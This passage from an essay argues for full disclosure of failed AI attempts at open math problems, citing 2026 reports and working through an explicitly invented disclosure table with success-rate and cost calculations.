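Another objection is that models improve, so lists of failures soon become misleading about what AI can do. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a set of open problems that its creators expected to be beyond public models. They gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and none of its answers passed both the checker and an AI judge. OpenAI's internal system then proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and the creators accepted ten as genuine.

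The failures still accurately record what GPT-6 Astra did with a two-hour limit, so a failure list should give the model version, budget and date next to each result. Later systems can then try the same problems, which makes an old list useful for measuring progress. The comparison in this case is imperfect because OpenAI changed the harness as well as the model. This case also shows why a disclosure should separate proposed solutions from accepted ones, because 11 of the 21 proposed solutions turned out not to solve the given problems.

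AI companies should disclose failed attempts even though mathematicians don't publish their own. A mathematician who publishes a theorem usually claims only that it is true, but a company that announces ten theorems for $2,000 is also making a claim about its product, which potential customers can't judge without knowing about the failures. The same standard should apply to a mathematician who says that an AI model solves problems reliably or cheaply. If a paper claims only the theorem, an account of how AI helped is enough.

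Mathematicians may also start to give more credit for unfinished work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends crediting "meaningful partial progress", even when AI has produced overlapping work. The recommendation is meant to treat researchers fairly, not to measure success rates, but it would give them a reason to write up attempts that fell short.

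### A sample disclosure

A team can disclose only the records it has kept. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI's researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts for their First Proof entry in February 2026. By contrast, *First Proof Second Batch* links to the AI solutions, referee reports and logs, so readers can examine the failures as well as the successes.

The following disclosure is for an invented result. A university team used an AI model to prove a conjecture about graph coloring and announced that the model succeeded on its second attempt, at a cost of $38.

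| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| System | Model Q, version 4.1, with web search. The prompt and harness code are public. |
| Problem pool | All 40 open problems in a 2019 survey of graph coloring. The team fixed the list before the first run but didn't register it. It last searched for published solutions on October 1, 2026. |
| What counts as an attempt | One run of the harness on one problem, including all subagents. |
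| Attempts per problem | Three problems solved, on attempts 1, 2 and 5. One stopped after two attempts because of a false success. Ten abandoned after two attempts. The other 26 had five attempts each. Total: 160. |
| Earlier runs | 20 attempts at four of the unsolved problems while the team was writing the prompt. None succeeded. |
| Budget and stopping rule | At most $60 per attempt and five attempts per problem, stopping when Lean accepted a proof. The team abandoned ten problems early because the output looked hopeless. |
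| Checker | Lean accepted four proofs. A specialist then compared the formal statements with the survey and rejected one because of a mistranslation. |
| Human choices | The team chose the survey, wrote the prompt and decided which problems to abandon. Nobody gave the model mathematical hints. |
| Total cost | $7,200 for the 160 attempts and $600 for the earlier runs, at public prices. People spent 90 hours on the project. |
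| Transcripts | The team has 178 of the 180 transcripts and lost two of the earlier ones in a disk failure. The three successful ones are public. The university library will keep the other 175 for ten years, and referees and other researchers may inspect them on request. |

From this, a reader can calculate several success rates and costs.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the problems did the model solve on the first attempt? | 1 / 40 | 2.5% |
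| What share did it solve within two attempts? | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| What share did it solve in the whole project? | 3 / 40 | 7.5% |
| What share of attempts succeeded, excluding the earlier runs? | 3 / 160 | 1.9% |
| What did each solved problem cost in computing? | $7,800 / 3 | $2,600 |
| What did it cost if people's time is worth $60 an hour? | ($7,800 + $5,400) / 3 | $4,400 |

The team's decisions to stop early don't affect the first two rates, because every problem had two attempts unless the first one solved it. The 7.5% probably understates the rate that five attempts at every problem would give, since 11 of the unsolved problems had only two. It is also imprecise, with an exact 95% interval of 1.6% to 20% if the survey is typical of open problems in graph coloring.

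The announced cost of $38 is accurate for the successful attempt, but the average computing cost per solved problem was 68 times as high. If the team had disclosed attempts only for the three problems it solved, readers would have seen three successes in eight attempts, or 38%, which is 20 times the success rate over all 160 attempts.

An inspector can check these figures without reading every transcript. The model provider's invoices should total about $7,800. If they came to $12,000, the extra $4,200 would pay for about 93 more attempts at the average cost of $45, and the team would have to explain how it spent the money.
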